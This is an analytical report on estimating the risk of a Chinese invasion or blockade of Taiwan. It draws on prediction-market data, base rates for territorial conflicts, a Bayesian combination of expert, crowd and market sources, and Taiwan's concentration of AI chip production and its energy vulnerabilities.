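Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* quotes the contract wording, which requires a "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion" of Taiwan's territory. Inhabited outlying islands count, but uninhabited ones don't. The contract would therefore resolve Yes if China captured one small inhabited island near its coast, even if every chip factory in Taiwan kept running. It would resolve No if China only imposed a blockade, even one that stopped every chip shipment. The wording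 is also broader than the Metaculus question about a full-scale invasion, which is one reason for the market to show a higher probability.

Traders could argue over whether Pratas, an island in the South China Sea with a Taiwanese garrison but no permanent civilian residents, counts as inhabited. They could also argue over China's intent if it fired missiles for a week and then stopped.

Polymarket settles such arguments through an outside system called UMA. Somebody proposes an outcome, anyone may dispute it within a set period, and holders of UMA's tokens then vote on any dispute. Polymarket also publishes clarifications of its rules. When American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January 2026, traders who had bet on an American invasion of Venezuela expected to be paid. Polymarket held that a raid to capture one man was not an invasion. A Chinese raid on Taiwan's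 leaders could start the same dispute.

Fan and colleagues dated events by the first public report that met a contract's rule, and the resulting outcomes matched Polymarket's own settlement for 98% of the contracts. This match is reassuring only about clear cases, because the researchers had kept only events that could be settled by a single report.

### How often prices warned of events that happened

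Polymarket has reported that a month before settlement, 90.4% of its prices were on the correct side of 50 cents. But 74% of its settled yes-or-no markets ended in No, so always answering "no" would have been 74% accurate. Fan and colleagues instead measured recall, the share of events that happened that the market had priced at 50 cents or more.

The researchers collected all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026, covering 2.37 million markets. From 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts, they drew 208 unscheduled events, such as strikes, ceasefires and calls between leaders. An AI agent searched the web at least twice for the first report of each event, and the researchers dropped events if the times it found still differed by more than six hours. For each event, they followed the busiest contract that had settled as Yes. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate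 decisions by five central banks.

| Time before the first report | Recall, geopolitical events | Recall, central-bank decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | – |
| One minute | 78% | – |

The gap exists partly because central banks meet on known dates. They also tend to hint at what they will do, whereas a government planning a surprise attack hides its intentions. Price differences among the geopolitical events fit this explanation. One day before the first report, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for the 49 military strikes.

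The figures also leave out some failures. The 43% covers only 132 of the 208 events, because none of the contracts the researchers followed was trading on the other 76 a week beforehand.

### Splitting a price into "whether" and "when"

A contract's price depends heavily on its deadline. Among contracts on events that happened, the median price the day before the event was 10 cents if the deadline was within a day after the event, and 78 cents if the deadline was at least 90 days after. Traders often expected the event, but not so soon.

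The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. Polymarket had listed contracts on such a strike with 63 deadlines during the year. A set of contracts on the same question with successively later deadlines is called a deadline ladder. One week before the strike, the contract for 28 February traded at 0.20, the one for 31 March at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. Counting similar questions, 18 contracts then trading would settle as Yes because of the strike, and only eight of them were above 0.50.

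Fan and colleagues read such a ladder as a single forecast. Here the December price, 0.75, is the chance of a strike at any point before the ladder ends. Dividing an earlier price by 0.75 gives the chance that a strike, if there is one, comes by that earlier date. For 28 February this is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. So

0.20 = 0.75 (whether) × 0.27 (when)

Someone who looked only at the 20-cent price would have thought a strike unlikely, even though traders gave it a 75% chance by the end of the year.

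The researchers then scored each part separately, using the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecast had given to what happened. The best possible score is zero. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the scores for the two parts add up exactly to the total. On the contracts for 28 February and 31 December alone, the traders scored log₂(0.20), or −2.3, of which −0.4 came from doubt about whether there would be a strike and −1.9 from misjudging its timing.

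Traders still knew something about the date. They gave the first week a 20% chance, but would have given it about 3% if they had believed in a 75% chance by December and an equal risk every day. Their timing was erratic, though. On 14 January the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 0.78, but no strike came. On 27 February, the day before the strike, the contract for 28 February had fallen to 0.07.

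Fan and colleagues applied the split to 282 ladders with 12,573 daily readings, including ladders whose event never happened. Prices beat the base rate by 0.25 bits a day in predicting whether the event would happen, where a bit is one unit of the logarithmic score. They beat a constant daily risk by only 0.04 bits in predicting when it would happen, so timing accounted for about one eighth of the information in prices. That share is uncertain because the ladders come from only 45 separate conflicts or crises, and the confidence interval for the timing gain includes zero.

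Almost all the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely. When they put it below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than an assumption of constant daily risk would have. The Taiwan ladder was below 20% in April, so a planner has no good reason to use it to predict the year. The raw prices also barely distinguish between the years, since they imply an annual rate of about 10.5% for both the rest of 2026 and all of 2027. A planner can reasonably take the contract with the latest deadline and spread its probability evenly over the time left.

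### Using the ladder as an alarm

Readers can also use a ladder to estimate the chance that an event will happen within the next seven days. An event followed within seven days of 3.9% of the daily readings. Fan and colleagues set the alarm level low enough to catch half of these cases. Alarms based on the whole ladder were right 26.5% of the time, compared with 21.1% for alarms based on a single contract.

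The whole-ladder alarm sounded before 50% of the events and on about 5.7% of the other days, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.057, or nearly 9. That is strong evidence, but it would raise a weekly risk of 0.1% only to about 0.9%. When the alarm did not sound, the ratio was 0.50/0.943, or 0.53, so a calm market should only roughly halve the estimated odds of a conflict within the week.

These are averages over the conflicts that Polymarket chose to list, many of which were already in the news, so the ratio for Taiwan could be quite different. Financial markets in general don't have a good record of predicting war. Fan and colleagues cite a study which found that bond markets tended to underestimate the risk of war before it broke out.

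### Are the prices squeezed towards 50%?

Even without interest or hedging, events priced at 70 cents may not happen 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with how the questions turned out. For each type of question and each length of time to the close, Le fitted the line

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

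If a is close to zero, the true odds are the price odds raised to the power b, which is the same form as the extremizing formula for crowd forecasts. If the slope b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%.

Political contracts on Kalshi had slopes of about 1.3 to 1.5 in most periods within two days of the close, 1.83 between two days and a month before it, and 1.73 more than a month before it. Polymarket's political contracts showed the same pattern, with an average slope of 1.45. With a slope of 1.83, a price of 70 cents a week before the close corresponds to a probability of about 83%. The correction also lowers low prices, and with a slope of 1.73 it turns the Taiwan contract's 17 cents into 6%.

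There are several reasons not to trust that 6%. Le's political questions are mostly about elections and American politics, and their slopes range from 0.54 for some contracts on the Trump administration to 4.02 for some on governors' races. One election settles many contracts at once, so the millions of trades represent far fewer independent outcomes. After allowing for this, Le attributes roughly half of the variation in slopes to estimation noise. Le also left out trades below 5 cents or above 95, where many contracts on rare wars trade.

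An election also has a known date, so a reader can look up the slope for the time remaining, which isn't possible for a war because nobody knows when it will start.

The study by Fan and colleagues tests prices on conflicts directly, and its result points the other way. When the whole ladder gave an event at least a 50% chance of happening within seven days, the event followed 44.5% of the time. If the prices had been calibrated, it would have followed at least half the time. High near-term prices on conflicts have therefore been somewhat too high, and Le's correction would have raised them further. Neither study has a good sample of low, long-range prices like Taiwan's, so this doesn't settle how to read them.

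The table applies each possible correction separately to the April prices.

| Reading of the April 2026 prices | Invasion by end of 2026 | Invasion by end of 2027 | Annual hazard for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 7.3% | 17% | 10.5% |
| No interest on the 2027 contract, lowest consistent estimate | 7.3% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| A dollar worth 1.5 times as much in war | 5.0% | 12.0% | 7.4% |
| Le's slope for political contracts over a month from closing | 1.2% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

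Applying all the corrections together would go too far, because tied-up money may be one cause of the compression that Le measured. The interest correction has the firmest basis, if the 2027 contract really paid no interest. Every correction lowers the estimate, so a planner should treat the market price as closer to an upper bound than a central estimate. When the price is this low, the main reasons it might still be too low are that traders doubt they could collect their winnings or have missed something.

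### Inside information

A person who knows the date of an attack can make far more from the nearest contract than from a distant one. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that in the hours before the strike on Iran, six newly created Polymarket accounts bought Yes shares for as little as ten cents and made about $1.2 million between them. At ten cents a share, a profit of that size requires a stake of only about $133,000. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) describes a major spike in bets on the war an hour before it began.

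Governments have started to prosecute suspected insider trading. American prosecutors charged a soldier over bets on the Maduro raid, and Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on military operations. Nechepurenko lists eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading on Polymarket, including bets on company announcements, and finds that the contracts consistently took the form "Will this happen by that date?"

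Estimates of total suspicious profits are less certain. Nechepurenko cites work by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir, who put them at about $143 million over two years. The trades they flagged won 69.9% of the time, but profitability was one of their criteria for flagging a trade, so a high win rate is less surprising.

Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, reports that large bets on unlikely war outcomes on Polymarket win 52% of the time. If the average price of those bets were 20 cents, a 52% win rate would mean a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 for each bet. The bets would be useful evidence if they were independent, but bets that the same strike will happen win or lose together, so a hundred winning bets may represent one well-predicted event. Some buyers may also have acted on public reports faster than others did.

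Fan and colleagues searched for insiders across the whole market by splitting the profits of 9.3 million trades in the same way as the forecasts. For example, someone who paid 20 cents on 21 February for a share in a strike by 28 February made 80 cents, about 7 cents from being right that a strike would happen and 73 cents from being right about when. Across all accounts, gains and losses totaled $836 million on timing and $662 million on whether events would happen.

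Most accounts that made money on timing were probably lucky. The researchers estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% of those that had bet on timing in at least five ladders had real skill, and between 7.0% and 10.7% of those active in ten or more. These accounts were large, and 62% of their volume came from posting offers and waiting for someone to accept, compared with 36% for other accounts. That looks more like professional dealing than a rush to trade on secret information.

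### How many hours of warning

Whatever these accounts knew, their purchases gave other people practically no warning days ahead. For each day, Fan and colleagues tested whether the previous 24 hours of buying by new, large or skilled accounts helped predict an event within the next one or three days. It added practically nothing once they accounted for current prices. Six new accounts buying Yes shares looks like a clear sign in hindsight, but new accounts also buy Yes shares in many markets where the event never happens.

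The daily test could easily miss a surge that began a few hours before an attack. Recall rose from 56% a day before the first report to 64% six hours before and 78% a minute before, so prices became more informative as the report approached. Part of this rise may be a dating error, if the searches missed earlier reports. In 157 of 353 contracts, the price settled near certainty before the first report found, typically about three hours before. Insider trading or missed reports could explain this, so three hours probably overestimates the usual lead.

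Insiders also have a reason to keep that lead short. They make money only while others will still sell to them cheaply, so an insider whose early or open buying warns everyone earns less. The $1.2 million made on the Iran strike reflects information that the price did not yet contain. Prosecutions should reduce the warning further, since the people most likely to know the date of an attack are soldiers and officials, who would risk prison by trading.

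Prediction markets give less reliable warning about Taiwan than about Iran. A Chinese officer who knew the date of an invasion would face severe punishment for a leak and might find it hard to use an American betting platform. The 2027 contract also has so few open orders that anyone willing to lose some tens of thousands of dollars could create a false alarm, perhaps to frighten investors or test Washington's reaction. A sudden jump in the price would still be a good reason to check with someone who has better information. If the jump did reflect a coming invasion, a chip buyer might have time to get a loaded cargo plane out of Taipei, but not to build up a stockpile.

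## Combining the sources into one probability

Planners can use Bayes' rule to combine expert judgments, crowd forecasts and market prices into one probability. They start with the odds implied by a base rate and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each source. The example here estimates the probability that China invades or blockades Taiwan's main island during 2027. Its likelihood ratios are illustrative, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

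### Base rates and the choice of reference class

The widest reference class is all pairs of states. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds that the gaps between new wars from 1823 to 2003 look like those of a process with a constant rate. The Correlates of War project, whose list most scholars use, counts 95 wars in that period, or about one every two years. The world had 191 states in 2001, or 18,145 pairs. If each war began between one pair, an average pair had about a 0.003% chance of war a year. That figure is nearly useless for Taiwan, because most pairs, such as Bolivia and Mongolia, have nothing to fight about.

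Pairs of states that dispute territory are a closer match. In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) found that territorial disputes generally raise the probability of war. Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay's *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* lists 843 territorial claims by one state against another, 27.5% of which led to at least one military clash with deaths.

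To turn a probability P over T years into an annual hazard f, a planner reverses the compounding formula:

f = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

ICOW Project's *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set* reports that 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe lasted a combined 6,052 years, or about 32 years each. If claims elsewhere lasted as long, 27.5% over 32 years is an annual hazard of about 1.0%. Frederick and colleagues also score how much each territory matters to both sides, based on factors such as a permanent population, a strategic location and ties of identity. Taiwan would score high. Among high-scoring claims, 39.6% led to deaths, or about 1.6% a year.

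A clash that kills one soldier is far from an invasion, though, so a stricter measure is how often force settled a claim. Of the 736 claims that had ended by 2001, 68 ended in conquest, or 185 including treaties that ratified a battlefield result. Over roughly 27,000 claim-years, that is between 0.25% and 0.7% per claim per year.

Frederick and colleagues see signs that deadly clashes over territory have become rarer, since only six of the 45 claims (13%) begun between 1990 and 2001 had produced any. But those claims were only about six years old on average when the data ended, so the rate was about 2.4% a year, higher than the long-run rate. The researchers' yearly counts of deadly disputes do show a decline, but a planner shouldn't halve the base rate because of the 13% figure.

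Nuclear weapons probably lower the risk of war. Six pairs of nuclear-armed rivals (the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, India with Pakistan and China, and China with the Soviet Union) have faced each other for a combined total of about 270 years. They have fought one war that killed more than a thousand soldiers, between India and Pakistan in 1999. This comparison applies to Taiwan only if China expects the United States to fight.

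| Reference class | Event | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair of states | New war | 0.003% |
| Territorial claims | Force settles the claim | 0.25–0.7% |
| Territorial claims | First clash with deaths | 1.0% |
| High-value territorial claims | First clash with deaths | 1.6% |
| Nuclear-armed rivals | War | 0.4% |
| India and Pakistan since 1947 | War (four in 79 years) | 5% |
| Taiwan since 1949 | Invasion or blockade of the main island (none in 77 years) | 1.3% |

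The last figure is not zero, even though there were no events in 77 years, because it uses Laplace's rule of succession. This standard correction adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1/79. The record is also evidence against a high annual risk. If the risk had been 4% a year, there would have been only about a 4% chance of 77 years without an event. But China lacked the ships to cross the strait in force for most of that time, so the record is weaker evidence about 2027 than a record of that length would normally be.

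The reference classes that resemble Taiwan at all have base rates from about 0.3% to 5%. The example starts from 1%, and this choice will affect the result more than any later step.

### What early-warning models can add

Researchers have built statistical systems that produce base rates for each country and month. The best known is ViEWS, from a team led from Uppsala University. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that forecasts violence in Africa up to 36 months ahead by combining 16 models for each country. On 2016–18 data, its Brier score for fighting that involves a government was 0.075, an improvement on the previous version's 0.097.

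Most of that skill comes from wars already under way. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute that works on the system, reported that it had named seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024. Copying the previous year's list might have done about as well. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a ViEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia with what followed. The forecast closely resembled the previous year's deaths, spread over a wider area. It put 19 map squares above seven deaths, but only seven squares reached that level. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) and *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) present models that use only past violence. One came close to the best ViEWS ensemble, and the other beat an earlier version of ViEWS on its main measure. OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022), a United Nations office, reviewed the field and found that a complex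 model based partly on water shortages had a worse Brier score (0.084) than a rule that extends current conflict into the future (0.057).

Taiwan is the kind of case where this method has the least information. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, studied outbreaks of deadly violence in about 190 countries. The chance of a new outbreak is close to 40% in the month after fighting stops, but about 0.2% a month after ten quiet years. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen outbreak a higher risk than a randomly chosen quiet month. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model using only each country's history of violence scored 0.92 overall, but 0.53 in countries with ten quiet years behind them. A model using news text scored 0.79 in those countries, partly because newspapers wrote less about trade and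 the economy before violence began.

An AUC of 0.79 is useful but modest. If the scores for outbreaks and quiet months follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that sounds in 10% of quiet months would catch about 44% of outbreaks. An alarm would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, enough to raise a monthly risk of 0.2% to about 0.9%.

*Saving Human Lives* (2014) gives more hopeful results for wars between states. News about tensions tends to rise well before these wars start, and a model using only information available at the time predicted their onset within a few months with up to 85% confidence. If this means that the model catches 85% of wars and raises a false alarm in 15% of quiet cases, an alarm multiplies the odds of war by 5.7 and raises a 1% risk to 5.4%. However, Taiwan has been in the news as a possible site of war for over five years, so an alarm based on news volume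 would have been sounding all that time.

Models based on slowly changing conditions predict where wars will happen better than when. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, checked forecasts that their institute had made for 2010 to 2018. The model had given at least a 50% chance to 30% of the civil wars that took place, with a false alarm rate of 0.6%, and at least a 30% chance to nearly 70% of them, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%. Dividing the share of wars caught by the false alarm rate gives likelihood ratios of about 50 and 20. But the model missed Libya and Syria in 2011, and the ratios would be much lower for new wars alone.

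Databases of past events can also miss a war between states. According to an essay in La Vie des idées, a German research institute's annual Conflict Barometer had classified the conflict between Russia and Ukraine as "non-violent", level 2 of 5. If such a system gives no warning about Taiwan, a planner should treat that as a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leave it out of the calculation.

### A likelihood ratio for each source

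Official statements are the easiest source to convert. Suppose the American agencies would report "no current plan", as they did in March 2026, before 90% of peaceful years and before 50% of years in which China attacked. The second figure is as high as 50% because Xi might decide late or hide the decision. The likelihood ratio for an attack is then 0.50/0.90, or 0.56. The March 2026 assessment counts only once, however many agencies contributed, because ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents it as the work of the whole intelligence community.

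Other lines in the same document should get a likelihood ratio of about 1. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) quotes the document's judgement that China "prefers to achieve unification without the use of force, if possible". This is weak evidence about whether China will attack, because nearly every government that has attacked a neighbour would also have preferred to get what it wanted without fighting.

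Warnings from commanders and China specialists have become routine. If they appear before 90% of war years and 60% of peaceful years, a warning multiplies the odds of war in the following year by 1.5.

Crowds and markets publish probabilities instead of evidence, but a planner can work out how strong a crowd's evidence must have been by dividing its odds by the base-rate odds, assuming it started from the same base rate. The RAND crowd's 1% for six months is about 2% a year, which gives a ratio of 2.0 against a 1% base rate. The Polymarket contract is harder to use because it covers small islands but not blockades. Carried forward to December and corrected for tied-up money, its July price is consistent with a chance as low as 6% by the end of 2027, a ratio of 6.3.

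The CSIS invasion game starts with the invasion, so it gets a ratio of 1 for whether one will happen. It could still lower the risk if Chinese leaders believed the result and were discouraged. If there is a 10% chance that the game would persuade them, and persuasion would halve a 2% risk, the risk falls to 1.9%, a change too small to matter here. Strictly, this would be an effect of the game on the risk rather than evidence about it. The game gets a ratio of about 3 for the claim that an American-backed defence would hold, which belongs in the part of the planner's calculation about the course of a war.

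| Source | Chance of this evidence before a war year | Before a peaceful year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from commanders and specialists | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Official "no current plan" | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| RAND crowd, about 2% a year | – | – | 2.0 |
| Polymarket, about 6% after correction | – | – | 6.3 |
| CSIS invasion game | 100% | 100% | 1 |

### Counting the same news once

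Multiplying the ratios gives 10.6, which turns 1% into 9.7%. This is higher than any of the forecasts used, and it is wrong because the calculation treats the sources as if each had separate information. Traders read the commanders' warnings and the intelligence assessment, forecasters check market prices, and specialists read the same satellite reports as everyone else. The surge of bets that Overton and Pan found before the war with Iran may have reflected separate information, but it came only an hour ahead.

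A simple correction shrinks the combined ratio according to how much the sources overlap:

combined ratio = (product of the n ratios)^(1 / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

The overlap, ρ, runs from 0 for sources that share nothing to 1 for sources that repeat each other. Two reports that each have a ratio of 3 give a combined ratio of 9 with no overlap and 3 with complete overlap. The formula is exact only if the sources are equally reliable, their errors follow bell curves and every pair overlaps equally. None of these conditions quite holds here, but the formula is still far more accurate than multiplying the ratios.

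For the four sources with ratios other than 1, an overlap of 0.7 makes the exponent 1/3.1.

| Overlap (ρ) | Combined ratio | Chance of invasion or blockade in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain multiplication) | 10.6 | 9.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8% |

The choice of 0.7 is a judgement, but some evidence supports a value near it. The extremizing power that worked best on Metaculus data was 1.55, which in a large crowd corresponds to an overlap of 1/1.55, or about 0.65. Overlap between a crowd and a market could be higher than between two forecasters. It could also be lower for some sources, since the RAND forecast dates from November 2025 and can't reflect the March assessment. Any value above 0.4 gives an answer between 1.8% and 2.9%, so a planner gains much more from applying some discount for overlap than from finding the right size for it.

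The same problem arises within ViEWS. Hegre and colleagues warn that when two of its models are highly correlated, the weighting method divides credit between them somewhat arbitrarily. They also test each model by dropping it and checking whether the combined forecast gets worse. A planner has no forecast scores for Taiwan but can still drop each source in turn to see which ones the combined probability depends on.

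| Source dropped | Estimate for 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Warnings | 2.2% |
| RAND crowd | 2.0% |
| Official assessment | 3.3% |
| Polymarket | 1.2% |

The result depends most on the official assessment and the market price. Relying on the market is a weakness because it is thinly traded and the least suitable of the four sources. A planner who distrusts the market should use 1.2% instead.

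### From one year to a range

A factory takes years to build, so its owner needs a cumulative probability. At a constant annual hazard of 2.1%, the chance of war over five years is 1 − 0.979^5, or about 10%. But the official assessment covers only 2027. If the hazard rises from 2028 to 3.3%, the estimate without that assessment, the five-year chance is about 15%.

The estimate also depends on the choice of crowd forecast. Metaculus' 40% chance of a blockade before 2030 is equivalent to about 12% a year, and using that instead of RAND's 2% would raise the estimate for 2027 from 2.1% to 3.8%.

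The range below keeps the combined ratio of 2.1 and varies the base rate. The low case takes its base rate from the record of nuclear-armed rivals. The high case doubles the central base rate, on the assumption that China's new fleet has made an attack more likely.

| Case | Base rate | 2027 | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4% | 8% |
| Central | 1% | 2.1% | 10% | 19% |
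| High | 2% | 4.2% | 19% | 35% |

A reasonable planner could therefore put the probability anywhere from about 1% to 4% for the coming year and from about 4% to 19% for the next five years. The published forecasts outside these ranges aren't necessarily wrong, but anyone who relies on one should be able to name the evidence that justifies it.

### Are the ratios invented?

The four ratios are mostly guesses, because nobody has a sample of 50 Taiwan crises from which to count how often an agency reported "no current plan". After the discount, though, an error in any one guess matters little. Doubling any one of the ratios raises the estimate for 2027 from 2.1% to only 2.6%. Using 0.42 for the official assessment, as the assumptions in the discussion of expert judgement imply, gives 1.9%. Doubling the base rate, however, doubles the estimate.

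The more serious worry is that a planner who wants a certain answer can adjust the ratios until they produce it. Two colleagues can guard against this by writing down their ratios separately, before either of them multiplies anything. If their ratios differ by a factor of two or more, the disagreement is worth researching. A planner who refuses to write down a ratio still has to decide how seriously to take the March assessment, but nobody else can check the reasoning.

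### Is a war over advanced AI without precedent?

No state has ever attacked another to stop it from building advanced AI or to seize its chip factories, so a base rate drawn from nineteenth-century border claims arguably doesn't cover such a war. But a war over Taiwan would also be a war over a territorial claim older than the chip industry, and the base rate already covers that part of the risk. AI adds a possible motive, so the question is how much it changes the existing risk.

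Suppose there is a 20% chance that China comes to believe the United States is about to gain a lasting lead in AI, and that this belief would triple the annual hazard. The five-year chance in the central case is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 28%, or about 14%. If the chance of such a belief were 50%, the five-year chance would be about 19%, the top of the range.

The closest precedents for going to war over a rival's lead in AI are the bombings of nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. American officials also considered attacking China's programme in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but did not. The attacked states were much weaker than their attackers, which gives reason to doubt that China would respond to an American lead in the same way. AI could also make an attack on Taiwan less likely, because Chinese companies want advanced chips too and an invader could hardly expect to capture the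 factories in working order. A planner who finds it equally plausible that AI raises or lowers the risk of war should leave the central estimate at 10% and widen the range at both ends.

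## Planning for computing power concentrated in Taiwan

An estimate that the chance of an invasion or blockade of Taiwan is about 10% over five years isn't enough for a company to decide whether to pay extra for chips made in Arizona. The company also needs to know how much of its supply comes through Taiwan, how a war would interrupt that supply, and what protection costs.

### How much of the supply comes through Taiwan

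Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. Estimates of how much the world depends on TSMC or on Taiwan vary widely because they measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Weakness for an AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chips | 92% | Comes from a 2021 source |
| Taiwan's share of chips below 10 nanometres | 69% in 2022, perhaps 47% in 2032 | Includes chips less advanced than the best AI processors |
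| TSMC's share of contract chipmaking | 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 | Covers all kinds of chip and TSMC's factories abroad |
| TSMC's share of advanced packaging | About 90% | Measures a company, not a place |
| American share of advanced capacity | 28% in 2030 | Is a forecast |

Logic chips do calculations, and advanced packaging joins them to fast memory to make a working AI processor. The 92% and 90% figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints. The 72.5% comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and the 69% and 47% come from a Boston Consulting Group study reported by the research firm TrendForce. SemiMedia published TrendForce's own estimate of 28% for the United States.

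The figures around 90% are the best guide for AI chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that virtually all advanced AI chips came from Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona factory had started making 4-nanometre chips by then, but they had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

That factory is now increasing its output and contributing to profits, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC plans to start moving equipment into a third factory in September 2027 and is preparing the site for a fourth. The second should begin making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, which reports on the company's October investor call. A factory in Japan should follow in 2028.

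Construction in Taiwan is faster still. TSMC plans 13 advanced chip and packaging factories there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put total planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion, but C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said the schedule would depend on the market. Wei also said a new process takes more than five years to develop and bring to high-volume production. Taiwan's economy minister thinks American capacity is unlikely ever to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)).

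Planners should look at the scarcest step in chip production. If the United States had 28% of advanced chipmaking in 2030 but only 10% of advanced packaging, a war that cut off supply from Taiwan would leave the country able to finish about 10% of the world's AI processors. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year deal with Amkor, a packaging company, to expand packaging in the United States. The progress of that deal matters as much to AI planners as the number of new chip factories.

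Most of the data centres that use these chips are outside Taiwan. American companies announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment in 2025, and TSMC has sent teams to check construction and power supply at American sites. Exact national shares are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes, for a fictional scenario, that the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. In a war confined to Taiwan, the chips already in those data centres would keep running, so the war would mainly threaten the supply of new ones.

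### From a conflict to lost computing power

A conflict could begin with a quarantine, in which Chinese coast guard crews stop and inspect merchant ships, or with a full blockade or an invasion. Each would affect chip factories differently, and the evidence is weaker for later steps in the chain of events.

| Link | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Peace to blockade or invasion | Base rates, official assessments, crowds and markets | The five-year estimate runs from 4% to 19% |
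| Blockade to loss of electricity | CSIS blockade game, fuel stocks | How strictly Taiwan would ration |
| Loss of electricity to loss of chips | TSMC's electricity use | Whom the government would supply first |
| Loss of imported materials to loss of chips | The 2026 Hormuz closure | Taiwan's own ports stayed open |
| Invasion to loss of staff and machines | Contingency plans | Nobody has tested them |
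| Loss of chips to slower AI development | Arithmetic about chip stocks | No forecast record |

The best evidence is about electricity. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, and liquefied natural gas supplies roughly half its power. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) reports that the island keeps 11 days of gas in reserve, rising to 14 days from 2027. It also keeps 40 days of coal, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. Coal lasted longer than 40 days in the CSIS blockade game, presumably because the game assumes rationing or larger stocks. Once it ran out, only 20% of normal electricity remained, which would stop all manufacturing, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

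In a report covered by Fox News, the analysts Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery estimate that a blockade could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks and force a choice between supplying electricity to hospitals and to chipmakers. Their estimate adds only a little support to the game's result, because both depend on the same facts about imported fuel.

In a severe power shortage, Taiwan would have to choose between TSMC and other electricity users. TSMC uses almost 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. If generation fell to half of normal, running TSMC at full output would take about a fifth of the remaining power. At 20% of normal, it would take about half. When the chip factories would close therefore depends on how Taiwan rations electricity as well as on its fuel stocks. The CSIS finding that all manufacturing would stop rests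 partly on an assumption about who would get power first.

The war with Iran tested Taiwan's supply of gas and helium. In 2025 Taiwan bought about a third of its LNG and 86% of its helium from Qatar. Chipmakers use helium for cooling and for detecting leaks. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) describes how the state gas importer found replacement cargoes, some of them originally bound for Japan and South Korea. The extra cost of gas and oil together was expected to reach about $6.5 billion by midsummer. Taiwan had no power shortages in the first months of the war. TSMC, which can recycle up to 80–90% of its helium, told Simorre in April that it saw no significant impact. Smaller chipmakers without recycling equipment faced delays and much higher costs.

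A planner should therefore lower the estimated chance that losing one supplier would stop TSMC. The episode is weak evidence about a blockade, because Taiwan got through it by bringing in other ships, which a blockade could stop.

An invasion could also leave the factories without their staff or working machines. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* considers scorched earth, sabotage and evacuating essential staff as ways to keep the factories from China. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) lists American plans to evacuate engineers, a US Army journal's proposal to bomb the factories, and a reported switch that lets ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, disable them remotely. These plans and proposals show that several governments and companies have thought about destroying or disabling the factories, but not how likely anyone would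 be to do so. *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* says that even China's interest in capturing the factories is uncertain, and that the answer is probably secret.

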